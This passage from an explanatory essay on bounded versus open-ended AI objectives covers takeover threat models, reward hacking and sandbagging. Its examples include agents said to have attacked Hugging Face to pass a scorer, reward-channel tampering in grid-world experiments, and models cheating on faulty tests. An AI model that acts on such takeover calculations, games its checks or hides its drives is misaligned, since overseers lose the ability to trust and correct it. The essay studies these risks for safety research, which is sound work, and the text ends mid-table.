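| 10(1 − e^(−x/1,000)) | 94% | 91% | 91% |

All three agents always prefer more, so the aggregation argument applies equally to each. But the third can never gain more than 10, and it will not gamble for any prize if its chance of winning is below 91 per cent.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to value resources roughly as the third agent does. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill think the same caution is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says that most people would apparently choose a happy life in the United States for certain over a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting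 a googol years (1 followed by 100 zeros).

This kind of caution fails when there is little risk. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain to win would still rebel. A very cautious AI might also prefer small, safe thefts to honest work. It would rather have a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 than a 51 per cent chance of being paid $394.

A second open-ended desire can undo the caution too. Suppose the third agent also values each unit at 0.0001 for some other purpose. It would now gamble on a 48 per cent chance of a million units, or a 0.1 per cent chance of a billion. Thornley and MacAskill have a similar worry that developers might train an AI to be cautious about points that they award, and find that it also cares about paperclips and will risk everything for those. They therefore recommend training caution about real resources, such as money and computing power, which are useful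 for almost any purpose. They conjecture that this would make the AI cautious about whatever else it values, since an AI that would take any risk for paperclips would also take any risk for the money to make them.

In extreme cases, ordinary resources do little to satisfy a drive. Salamon imagines an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach that number, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole, but if reaching it takes the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

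Now suppose the maximum is far beyond what the universe could hold. The AI might assign a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to strange physics that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected number of copies would then be 10¹⁸⁰, so the AI would put everything it has into physics experiments. Salamon suggests that this could leave it fairly cautious about ordinary resources, because having a thousand times as much of the universe wouldn't make its experiments a thousand times as good. So an agent with an enormous appetite isn't always willing to risk what it has to get more.

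### Never certain and always on guard

A goal with a clear limit can also lead to endless activity. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could keep using energy to become more certain that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

Checking and guarding can both use unlimited resources, but they justify very different risks. If a red car is worth 100 to the AI, and the AI is 99.9 per cent sure that the car is red, certainty would add only 0.1. The AI might use every resource it could get without risk for further checks, but it would gamble its present position only if its chance of success were above 99.9 per cent. An AI that thought the car was as likely to be blue as red would gamble at any chance above 50 per cent. Doubt is therefore most dangerous when it is large, as it seems to have been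 for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were never sure of passing.

Guarding can justify much larger risks. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for every year the car stays red, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody repaints it for good. The car then stays red for 1,000 years on average. If the AI could take control of everything nearby and lower the yearly risk to one in a million, the average would be a million years. It would risk losing the car to attempt this if the chance of success were above 0.1 per cent, even though it wants only one red car.

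Thomas Hobbes explained human ambition in a similar way in *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He thought all people had "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He said that people who don't want more pleasure and could be content with moderate power may still seek more power, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they need to live well. Even kings, who have the most power, try to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad.

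Hobbes adds that a king who has secured his power goes on to want something else, such as fame, pleasure or admiration. He thinks happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next, so a person could satisfy every desire in turn and never run out of them. Insecurity therefore explains only part of the restlessness he describes.

An agent that seeks power because it is insecure can also seek protection from others. Hobbes says that fear of death and the wish for an easy life make people willing to obey a "common power" that protects them. A person who trusts the courts has less need for a private army. An AI that wanted to keep its car red might rely on laws against vandalism, if it expected them to last and to cover its car. But the stronger it was compared with everyone else, the less the law would add to the protection it could provide for itself.

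### Short horizons and narrow goals

The calculation for the guard assumes that a year in the distant future matters as much as this one. If the AI discounts each later year by a factor of 0.99, the car is worth about 91 to it under the 1 in 1,000 risk and about 100 under the one-in-a-million risk. It would then gamble only if the chance of success were above about 91 per cent, because the prospect of guarding the car for a million years no longer adds much.

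Discounting also discourages plans that take time. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step by cooperating. It could instead spend ten steps taking over, earning nothing, and then earn 2 per step forever, with no chance of failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 10 and taking over about 7. With 0.99, cooperating is worth 100 and taking over about 181. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* reaches the same conclusion more generally. Short-sighted agents don't confront people even under a considerable risk of shutdown, while a far-sighted agent might take over at the slightest opportunity.

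This protection works only if a takeover is slow compared with the agent's horizon. It can also backfire. Salamon describes an AI that cares only about the next second's reward, as measured by a clock, and so could tamper with the clock. If its designers gave it a better definition of time, it might try to build a time machine to return to the seconds that counted most. Such an AI also wouldn't be much use for a project that took a month.

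Limiting an AI's concern to one place helps less than it seems to. The AI with the car cares about only a few square metres, but anything in the universe might be useful for protecting them. A time limit helps more, because an AI that cares only whether the car is red at noon on Friday has no reason to build defences that last beyond noon. It may still use a great deal of resources before then.

### Costs that other agents impose

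In the first gamble, the agent lost everything if it failed, so it demanded about a 91 per cent chance of success before trying for 1,000 units. If it stood to lose only 1 of its 100 units, it would try at any chance above about 9 per cent. Whether an agent acts on an open-ended drive therefore depends partly on what others do to it if it fails and what they offer it if it doesn't try. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AI aggression depends mainly on how the outcome of cooperating compares with the outcomes of successful and failed aggression. Paying an AI to cooperate would be one way to change that comparison.

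Resistance can also make expansion not worth the resources it takes. In the model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI first takes resources from the weakest people and uses them to gain power over stronger ones. It can end up with everything if the power it gains at every stage is worth more to it than the resources it uses. A rival who would take too many resources to overcome could stop it, unless what the AI could gain afterward made up for them. The AI would still want just as much as before, but it would have no worthwhile way of getting it.

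If nobody can resist an AI, a very small gain may be enough to make it act. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap for the sunlight that reaches Earth would reduce the AI's energy by about 0.000000045 per cent. He compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, and expects the AI to refuse, as the man would.

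By the same numbers, even slight concern for people could make a difference. If the AI valued all the Sun's energy at 10,000 points, Earth's share would be worth about 0.0000045, and a concern for people worth a thousandth of a point would easily outweigh it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would save us, and think that even an AI that wanted to keep humanity around would probably be bad for us. They also note that both species of chimpanzee are endangered although many people care about them, because people want land and wood too. But the people who clear the forests are mostly not the ones who care about chimpanzees, whereas a single AI with both desires would have to weigh them against each other.

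### Why people with open-ended desires live within limits

Most people would like more money or acclaim than they have, but few do anything drastic to get it. This suggests that one open-ended desire is not enough to make an agent dangerous.

In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that most people lack the opportunity. They say that many people who seem lazy grab everything they can in a board game, and that few people could easily earn a billion dollars or create servants much cleverer than themselves. In *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they ask people who claim to have no great ambitions to imagine a friendly genie that reliably grants what a person really wants and warns of any side effects. They suggest that these people would at least consider asking it to wipe out malaria.

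Most people probably would, and that is good evidence that they prefer more even when they do nothing about it. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do to get more, because the genie removes the effort, the danger and the harm to others that normally hold people back. A person who would make the wish might still refuse to rob a bank to pay for mosquito nets.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a sufficiently powerful AI would find nearly everything as easy as making a wish, so effort and danger would restrain it very little. Concern about harming others could still restrain it, if it had any. Eric Schwitzgebel is more hopeful about this in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), a response to their book. He agrees that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but thinks developers could aim to make it humble, cautious and multilateral.

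*Can we just make it lazy?* also questions whether restraint would last. It describes a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind to do all their work. An AI that disliked effort could do the same, or could even remove its own laziness if that took little trouble. This is a good objection to relying on laziness, because a lazy agent has no reason to want others to be lazy. It is weaker against an AI that doesn't want people to lose control, since that AI would also have a reason not to build a successor that would take control from them.

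Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument about adding up desires is a simplification. Their underlying claim is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than pushing a little and then stopping. They predict that training an AI to stop would change it only superficially, and that the change wouldn't last as the AI grew more capable and modified itself. The argument about adding up desires can't establish this prediction about training. Someone could accept every step of that argument and still think that training could produce an AI whose open-ended desires are too cautious, or too constrained by its other desires, to do much harm.

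### When every desire has a limit

An AI with no open-ended desires could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that satisfying it might take a great deal. An AI that would be content with one galaxy might want ours. It might also see people as a threat, especially if they could build a rival AI. And since its work would start on Earth, it could make the planet uninhabitable while gathering resources, without aiming to harm anyone.

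A want's modest limit doesn't restrain an agent while the want is unmet. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger, which takes little to satisfy but would lead almost anyone to lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat. An agent that has only the satiable want worth 100, and hasn't met it, has nothing to lose, so it would gamble at any chance of success. The agent that also has an open-ended drive, but already has its 100, wouldn't risk that 100 for 1,000 units unless the chance of success was at least 91 per cent.

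## Objectives with a built-in limit

A designer can try to prevent open-ended drives by building a limit into the objective, so that the system gains nothing by exceeding it. For example, if an assistant's score for an answer is min(x, 2), where x is the number of reassuring sentences, a third reassuring sentence doesn't raise the score. Such proposals differ mainly in how the objective treats amounts beyond the limit and in how they handle goods that have no natural limit.

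### Taking the first option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing the first option that passes a threshold. For example, a seller who wants at least £300,000 for a house accepts the first offer of that much or more and doesn't wait for a better one.

A threshold could prevent an AI from spending enormous effort on tiny gains. Suppose an agent thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of having done its task correctly, and each check halves the remaining doubt. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it stops after two checks, while a maximiser would keep checking.

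The threshold applies to the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face wrongly believed that the scorer would reject obvious cheating, so a 95 per cent threshold might not have stopped them any sooner.

A satisficer also has no preference among the options that meet its threshold. If it needs at least 100 paperclips, a plan to make 100 qualifies, and so does a plan to turn a whole town into paperclips. It carries out whichever plan it considers first.

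### Several goals, each with a set point

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, wants objectives that count too much as bad, as well as too little. His model is homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and energy near their set points. An AI of this kind would have many goals at once, each with its own target, and it would lose value for missing a target in either direction. A simple version adds up the squared distances:

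$$U = -\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

Here xᵢ is the current amount for one goal and xᵢ* is its target. Unlike a satisficer, this agent prefers 100 paperclips to a town full of them if its target is 100.

Squaring the distances also discourages the agent from sacrificing one goal for another. Suppose two goals each have a target of 10 and the agent has to fall 4 units short in total. Missing one target by 4 gives a penalty of 16, while missing each by 2 gives a penalty of 8. Without squaring, the penalty would be 4 either way.

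Money and protection against future risks don't fit this scheme well, because an agent can usefully store them in advance, which it can't do with eating. Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for such goals. Suppose an agent has 10 units to divide between two goals and values each amount x at ln(1 + x). Putting everything into one goal is worth about 2.4, while an even split is worth about 3.6.

Diminishing returns make the agent spread its efforts, but it still prefers more at every level. By Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about mixed desires, one such goal is enough to keep the whole agent from ever having enough. Pihlakas expects the goals with set points to restrain the agent, because squared penalties grow quickly and logarithms grow slowly. For instance, doubling a large fortune adds only about 0.69 to the agent's score, while moving one regulated quantity from its target to one unit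 away subtracts 1. The agent would therefore turn down a second million if getting it caused that shift. But this result depends on the units. If the designer measured the regulated quantity in units ten times as large, the same shift would subtract only 0.01, and the agent would take the money.

Critics have asked what would stop such an agent from creating a tireless helper that builds ever thicker walls around its 100 paperclips. Pihlakas replies that each further wall adds less protection than the last, and that the agent would have to count any damage the helper did to the agent's other goals. He also thinks the example misdescribes the task, because whoever ordered the paperclips will probably come and take them away, so nobody needs the count to stay at 100 forever.

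The point about the order is good, and designers can act on it by making the goal a finished delivery instead of a permanent state. The point about damage is weaker because it protects people only if one of the agent's other goals covers what the walls would harm and the agent foresees the harm.

### Reducing errors to zero

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts from 2025, advises against giving AI agents reward functions at all. It argues that a reward maximiser can never get enough reward, and that anything insatiable is dangerous. On this account, people and animals work more like a set of thermostats. They track several errors, such as being too cold or too hungry, and try to bring each one to zero. Someone lying on a warm beach with a drink has almost no errors left to correct, so they are happy to stay there.

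One example is an AI that delivers parcels for the postal service. If it gets a reward for every delivery, it has a reason to make as many as possible, by any means and under the loosest definition of "parcel". If it instead tries to minimise delivery time, it might stage a coup to stop people from sending parcels, but it would have nothing left to do once they stopped. Slime Mold Time Mold regards this as the safer failure, since the AI wouldn't go on to consume the universe. A reader objected that the AI might take control of as much matter as possible to ensure that nobody could ever send a parcel again. An error that is zero today could rise tomorrow, so an AI that cares about future errors has the same reason to keep guarding against change as the one that wanted its car to stay red.

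Minimising a quantity is also equivalent to maximising its negative. An agent that minimises (x − 2)², for example, makes the same choices as one that maximises −(x − 2)². Lambert's thermostat maximises a reward, but heating the room past the target temperature doesn't increase that reward. The useful part of the advice is to choose a quantity whose best value the agent can reach.

One worry is that error-reducing agents would still gather power for later use. The series' answer is that people, dogs and squid don't spend their free time doing this. People often watch television instead. This is some evidence that set points can produce rest, but fatigue also makes animals rest, so a machine with the same set points might behave differently. The good safety record of ordinary control systems doesn't settle the matter either, since a thermostat, for example, is harmless partly because it can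 only switch a heater on and off.

A set point can produce unlimited growth if it applies to a rate of change. In Slime Mold Time Mold's example, an AI that runs a greenhouse has a target of doubling the number of plants every week. Its error is zero only while the doubling continues. Starting from one plant, it would need more than a billion after 30 weeks.

### A capped reward and a reset button

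All these proposals describe what an agent would do if it pursued its objective well. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether an agent trained with an ordinary learning method would learn that behaviour. The main task was a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, reduced slightly for each step taken.

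The agents also had three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up an object and open a door. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to 1, until the matching event relieves it. The drive level is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model of hunger, the reward is the fall in the drive level. The rewards therefore cancel over an episode in the same way, and their total can't exceed 0.75.

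Metoyer then gave some agents an action that sets all three needs to zero without achieving anything in the grid. An agent that uses it at the first step receives the full 0.75. Later uses bring no net gain. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, which reduces the agent's total reward by 0.03. Another reset only restores that 0.03.

An agent that fails the task can therefore never earn more than 0.75, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets them once and then walks to the goal earns far more. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best solution Metoyer checked had a discounted return of at least 1.46. The highest-return behaviour includes doing the task, along with a little tampering.

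Each agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The four settings varied whether the needs grew slower or faster and whether training included a common step that rescales the learning signal in each batch. Across all four, 71 of 80 runs learned the task when the reset had no effect, compared with 2 of 80 when it worked. In a second task, where the agent has to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, 20 of 20 runs learned the task when the reset had no effect, and none of 20 did when it worked.

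The next results all come from the door task, with slow growth and rescaling:

| What the agent's reward included | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |
| The same, with a cost of 1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

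The needs helped a great deal when the agent could relieve them only by making progress, but they were worse than having no needs when it could reset them without making progress.

The agents' use of the reset doesn't look much like addiction, although Metoyer calls the result wireheading, meaning that an agent acts on its own reward channel instead of on the world. An agent that chose among its seven actions at random would use the reset on about 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents used it on only 6 to 10 per cent of steps when the needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when they grew faster. Their choices stayed close to random in every setting. They usually picked up the key, but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Metoyer considers it safer to say that the agents never learned the task than that they learned to tamper with their reward.

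A likely explanation is that random wandering already met the agents' needs almost well enough. A random agent would reset its needs about 91 times in a full episode, which should keep them low throughout. The trained agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the most they could get from their needs, so they had little left to learn from the signal, and they reached the goal too rarely for its reward to stand out. Nearly all reached it at some point, but of the 77 that found the goal and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the way. Metoyer hasn't tested this explanation. One test would be to train agents on the same task with a reset that worked only once per episode, so that a random agent could no longer keep its needs low.

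These agents' failure was mild compared with an insatiable drive, because they settled for about 0.7 when they could have had at least 1.46. But some agents with no working reset developed something closer to a compulsion. When the needs grew quickly, agents in the door task learned to pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again for whole episodes. None did this at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The behaviour loses reward because it relieves only one need. The other two climb towards their maximum of 1, which by itself brings the total down to about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. A system whose objective has a firm ceiling can therefore still repeat one action endlessly, even when doing the task would earn it more.

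### How far the door experiments go

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One was that agents would keep resetting their needs despite a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to do so at least once per episode and 3 to learn the task, but 7 did so and all 20 learned the task. Another was that agents in the ball task would pick up and drop the key for ever. Some did this early in training, but almost all stopped. A formula for predicting how tempting this behaviour would be also failed, as did the hypothesis that returning needs would make agents learn faster by giving them a sense of urgency.

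Contrary to the forecast, a modest penalty was enough to change the agents' behaviour, which is good news for designers. The right size for the penalty isn't obvious, though. In a simplified version of the grid, the best policy stops using the reset when the penalty is about 0.011. In the experiments, the agents' behaviour changed somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, with no values tested in between. A designer who knows about a shortcut could also remove it, so a penalty is useful mainly when the action has some legitimate purpose.

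The experiments cover two small tasks and one learning method with nearly fixed settings. One setting gives the agent a small reward for keeping its choices varied, which could matter a lot for agents whose choices stayed near random. Metoyer's check that solving earns more reward came after the experiments and used sampled layouts and an agent that could see the whole map, whereas the real agents saw only the squares around them. The program also failed to register door openings during the first episodes of training. These limitations don't affect the 0.75 ceiling, which holds for any sequence of events, but a different learner might well have found the better behaviour. Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen when developers train a language model on a signal it can satisfy by itself, but says the data provide no direct evidence for this.

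### Language models with explicit targets

In the gambling experiments, language models often raised targets they had set for themselves. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) instead gave models their targets and penalised them for overshooting. It tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, with ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At each step, the model received the current state and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

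With a single quantity to keep near its target, both models mostly succeeded. They corrected for random ups and downs and rarely went wrong.

With two such quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to consume too much of the second resource at step 8. By step 30 that quantity was about 300 above its target of 100, and by the end it was nearly 11,000 above. The model kept the first quantity close to its target. In another run, it managed both well for about 40 steps before the second began to climb.

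In a third task, which had no targets, the models could harvest 10 units per step, divided between two goals. They were told that each additional unit would bring less benefit as that goal's total grew, so the sensible policy was an even split, but both models tended to put everything into one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with fairly balanced harvests, shifted towards the first goal, and gave it all 10 units at every step from step 11. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If value grows with the logarithm of the total, another unit for the second goal would at that point have been worth about seven times as much as another for the first. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but such runs still occurred.

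In the last task, the models harvested potatoes that grew back faster when they left more in the ground. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many. GPT-4o mini fell into pointless cycles, such as taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes over and over.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as resembling the behaviour of a runaway optimiser, and they suggest that models may fall back on maximising under uncertainty. They also consider a rival explanation, that the model may simply be copying its own earlier answers. Language models continue patterns in text, and by the middle of a run those answers make up most of the text the model is given.

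The most extreme run fits copying better than maximising. From step 31, GPT-4o mini's requests for the second resource went from 15 units to 20, 25, 30 and 35, and with short interruptions they kept rising by 5 until they reached 325. The supply was unlimited, so a model maximising the resource could have requested a million units at once. A run of the harvesting task was similarly regular. GPT-4o mini divided its 10 units as 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and finally 0 and 10, the last split possible, where it stayed.

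Copying doesn't fully explain the runaway behaviour, because models with only one quantity to regulate also had a long list of their own answers to copy, yet did well. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours the copying explanation and leaves open why the behaviour appears only with several goals. Researchers could test this explanation by hiding the earlier answers. The current state contained everything the models needed for these tasks, so a model should stop drifting if it was copying and continue if it has a real tendency to maximise.

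The set-up may also have encouraged excess, because the models were instructed to "optimise for the best rewards" and consuming a resource earned some reward apart from its effect on the target. This can't be the whole explanation either, since the instructions for the single quantity described the rewards in much the same way.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the patterns by reading the records of individual runs, and they give no overall failure rates. Their examples show that such drift happens, but not how often. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models, so it is unclear whether current systems would behave this way.

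### From a bounded objective to bounded behaviour

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training language models on objectives with set points and diminishing returns might prevent these failures, because balancing the goals would then be the best strategy. *BioBlue* doesn't test this, because it only describes targets to models already trained on something else. A model could interpret the target correctly and still overshoot it because of habits from its earlier training.

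Metoyer's results are a reason for caution about relying on bounded objectives. Reaching the goal was already the best strategy for those agents, yet nearly all of them failed to find it. Adding a limit to an objective changes which behaviour would score highest, but whether training finds that behaviour also depends on other things, such as how often the learner comes across it by chance and whether an easier behaviour scores nearly as well. A developer who uses a bounded objective would still have to watch the trained system over long runs, since GPT-4o mini could look moderate for its first 40 steps.

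### Who would choose the set points

Animals' set points evolved, but someone has to choose a machine's. Pihlakas lists badly chosen targets among the risks of his proposal. A system might neglect a goal whose target is too low, or damage its other goals while pursuing a target it can't reach. Suppose an assistant has a target of 95 per cent approval, but its users never approve of more than 80 per cent of its answers, whatever it does. Although its objective has a limit, the assistant would never reach it, so in practice it would behave much like a system with an open-ended drive for approval.

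Growth targets are an even easier mistake to make, because organisations set them all the time. A company that tells an AI to keep revenue growing by 10 per cent a year has given it a set point, but meeting that target for a century would require revenue to reach nearly 14,000 times its original level.

For many goods, the right amount also varies from person to person. Two reassuring sentences may suit one frightened patient, while another wants none and a third needs a long conversation. A fixed amount will be wrong for many users, and far off for some. If the system instead uses what each person says and does to estimate how much they need, that estimate is one more learned proxy.

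The people who choose the targets may also have reasons to set them high. A company that earns more when people use its assistant for longer has little to gain from setting a low limit on that use. Pihlakas also worries that AIs without limits might gain power at the expense of AIs with them. People could also manipulate a system that gives high priority to staying near its targets, by pushing one of its quantities so far out of range that the system drops everything else to correct it.

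Users could reasonably choose some set points, such as how much reassurance or detail they like. A limit on how much money or computing power an AI may hold is different because it affects people who never use the system and have no say in its settings.

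## Satisfying unintended drives cheaply

Developers may discover that a trained system has an unintended drive, such as wanting high scores. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in March 2026 that developers should often give such a system what it wants if doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch it acting against them.

Mallen compares these unintended drives to hunger, which does little harm as long as people can eat without stealing. If an AI wants a grader to give its answer full marks, developers can arrange that at almost no cost. If it wants a training update that reinforces what it did, they can compute the update on a copy of the model and never deploy the copy. Mallen estimates that doing this for every answer would add about 70 per cent to the cost of running the model.

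He also compares hungry and well-fed dogs. A hungry dog obeys eagerly while its trainer controls the food, but helps less when it is out of sight or has found a spilled bag of biscuits. Similarly, an AI that does safety research for a high score may find easier ways to get one, because developers can't fully check the research. An AI that already has the score and also wants to help could concentrate on the research.

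### Finding a payment that is enough

Developers start with a task like those the AI will do in deployment. They choose a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for an AI they catch misbehaving, and a satiation level, such as 0.99. At that level, they look for a payment, S, that the AI finds about as attractive as a 99 per cent chance of getting what it most wants among the things they can easily provide, and a 1 per cent chance of the neutral outcome. Developers have to honour these offers, because an AI that expects them to break their promises has no reason to reveal what it wants. After repeating this on many kinds of task, they give the AI S whenever it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

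Suppose an AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), and its developers are willing to pay it up to $1,000. A payment of about $460 is then worth 99 per cent as much to the AI as the full $1,000. If the developers were willing to pay up to $1 million, about $460 would still be worth 99 per cent as much as the full amount. To reach 99 per cent, an AI that values every dollar equally would need $990 in the first case and $990,000 in the second.

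If the maximum were $1,000, both AIs would accept an affordable payment, and developers could easily miss the second AI's open-ended drive. Repeating the procedure with different maximums would help reveal it.

### When the AI would cooperate

Let the thing the AI wants most be worth 1 and the neutral outcome 0. Suppose a successful takeover would bring the AI that thing and a failed one would bring nothing. If q is the probability the AI gives to developers keeping their promise, cooperating is worth 0.99q on average. An AI with only cheap wants therefore cooperates as long as its chance of a successful takeover, p, satisfies

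$$p < 0.99 \times q$$

When q is 0.9, the limit is about 0.89. If the AI instead expected cooperation to get it what it wants only half the time, it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 0.5.

Raising the satiation level from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the limit only from 0.891 to 0.899, while raising trust from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.98. Once satiation is nearly complete, developers therefore gain more by increasing trust.

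Mallen applies the idea to a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about an AI called Alex. Developers punish Alex whenever they catch it cheating, which trains it to cheat in ways they can't detect. Eventually it is confident enough to take over. In Mallen's version, the developers give Alex full reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, so it has much less to gain by cheating or taking over. The story isn't evidence that a real system would respond this way.

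### The trial with Claude Opus 4.6

Mallen tried a simple version of the procedure on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He gave it a draft of his proposal and asked it how the Stamp Act was relevant to the American Revolution. He also let it choose between a $50 donation to charity, rising to $55 if its answer was good, and a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

The model answered the history question in both of the conversations he published. In one, it chose the donation but denied having any lasting desire for reward, money, praise or continued existence. In the other, it refused to choose, and a summary of its reasoning included the line "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up."

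This shows very little. In the conversation where the model chose the donation, Mallen had accidentally made that option at least as good as the gamble, so the choice revealed nothing about how much would satisfy the model. The model might have given these answers because it had no such drives, because it couldn't detect them, or because it thought it should hide them. Mallen had only the chat interface, so he could offer money and praise but not a training reward, which is closer to what he expects such an AI to want. A model that seeks high scores also has little reason to cheat on an easy history question.

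The full procedure relies on choices across many real tasks, so it depends less on what a model says about itself. (To look for score-seeking in particular, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give models contrasting beliefs.)

### Objections to paying

Some wants are harder to satisfy than they sound. For example, an AI might want its training updates to shape the model that the company uses, or want reward only as a means to power. If no fixed payment is enough, Mallen suggests offering a lottery with at least a 99 per cent chance of the largest prize developers can afford. By design, this is at least as good as the gamble in the procedure, but it won't restrain an AI that could get something far better by taking over.

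Other wants are hard to test honestly. For example, an AI might want developers to store its weights permanently. Developers will either store them or not, so they can't honestly keep offering storage in each new task to see what the AI would give up for it.

Satisfying some of an AI's wants can also let a worse one determine its behaviour, just as well-fed people who hate their government have more time to organise a rebellion. Mallen imagines an AI whose motivation is 90 per cent wants that are easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambition for power. He expects that once the easy wants are satisfied, the AI would act almost as if it were entirely ambitious, although it would be more afraid of getting caught.

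Suppose the AI values full scores at 90 points and power at 10, and a successful takeover would bring all 100 while a failed one would bring nothing. If it currently gets 45 of the 90 points for scores, it would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 45 per cent. If developers reliably give it all 90, it would need a chance above 90 per cent. Satiation therefore makes open rebellion less attractive in this case. But an AI with a guaranteed score no longer has to make its research good enough to pass inspection, so it can do poor research on purpose and lose nothing unless someone catches it.

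Mallen's reviewers disagreed most about effort. Some couldn't see why a satisfied AI would be less useful, while others were almost certain it would be. An AI might keep repairing a program after ten failed tests because it wants the score, and give up sooner if it already has the score. A bonus helps only if the AI has very little aversion to effort. When the guaranteed reward is worth 0.99 of the best available outcome, the bonus can add at most 0.01, so the AI will stop once its aversion to further work outweighs that gain.

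Developers could train the AI to work hard despite the guarantee. But the AI might then stop being satisfied with the guaranteed reward, just as people get used to a higher income. Mallen replies that a large drop in effort would be partly reassuring, because an AI that doesn't bother to pursue the last bit of score probably wouldn't take over the world for it. This is plausible if the AI has become lazy, but not if it is working badly on purpose.

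Satiation fails when an AI is nearly certain that it could take over. Mallen accepts this and doubts that a vastly more capable AI would stay under human control unless it was mostly aligned. A weaker AI might also rebel because it overestimates its chances. He thinks satiation is most useful for an AI that largely wants to help and couldn't yet take over, but whose drive for high scores makes its safety research careless.

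### Installing a want that is easy to meet

Guaranteeing a model a score can't stop it from cheating out of habit. If training has taught it to end a program early whenever it can't pass the tests, it may keep doing so even if it doesn't want a score. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* therefore proposes deliberately giving the model a harmless desire for scores. The term "spillway" comes from the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam.

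Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on its current task. A score of 1 would fully satisfy this want. If faulty tests later rewarded cheating, training would ideally strengthen this want instead of something more dangerous, such as a desire for power. In deployment, developers would truthfully tell the model that it will score 1 whatever it does. The want would then stop affecting its choices, and the model would act on its other motives.

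The score here is whatever the developers' scoring rule gives the work, so an AI that wants a high score would gain nothing by altering a stored number. Similarly, a student can care about the grade an essay deserves, even if the teacher records the wrong one. Redwood Research also suggests explaining the want to the model by comparing it to hunger, but notes that people store food for later and prefer some foods to others, whereas the AI should care only about its current task and value every full score equally.

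The plan could backfire. A model that learns to care about scores may cheat earlier and more often in training, and some of that cheating could become habitual. The model might use some skills only when a score is at stake. Its desire for scores could displace better motives during training, leaving little to guide it once that desire is satisfied.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a first test with Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on documents about a fictional AI with a limited desire for scores, and then on 200 examples of that AI deciding to cheat because it was "unsatiated". They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an honest solution couldn't pass. The model could see the tests and earn full reward by copying the expected answers into its program. Throughout the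 reinforcement learning, the researchers told the model in its instructions that it was unsatiated. Afterwards, they told it that it was satiated and gave it new problems.

They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, hoping that it won't cheat without that permission:

| Training method | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
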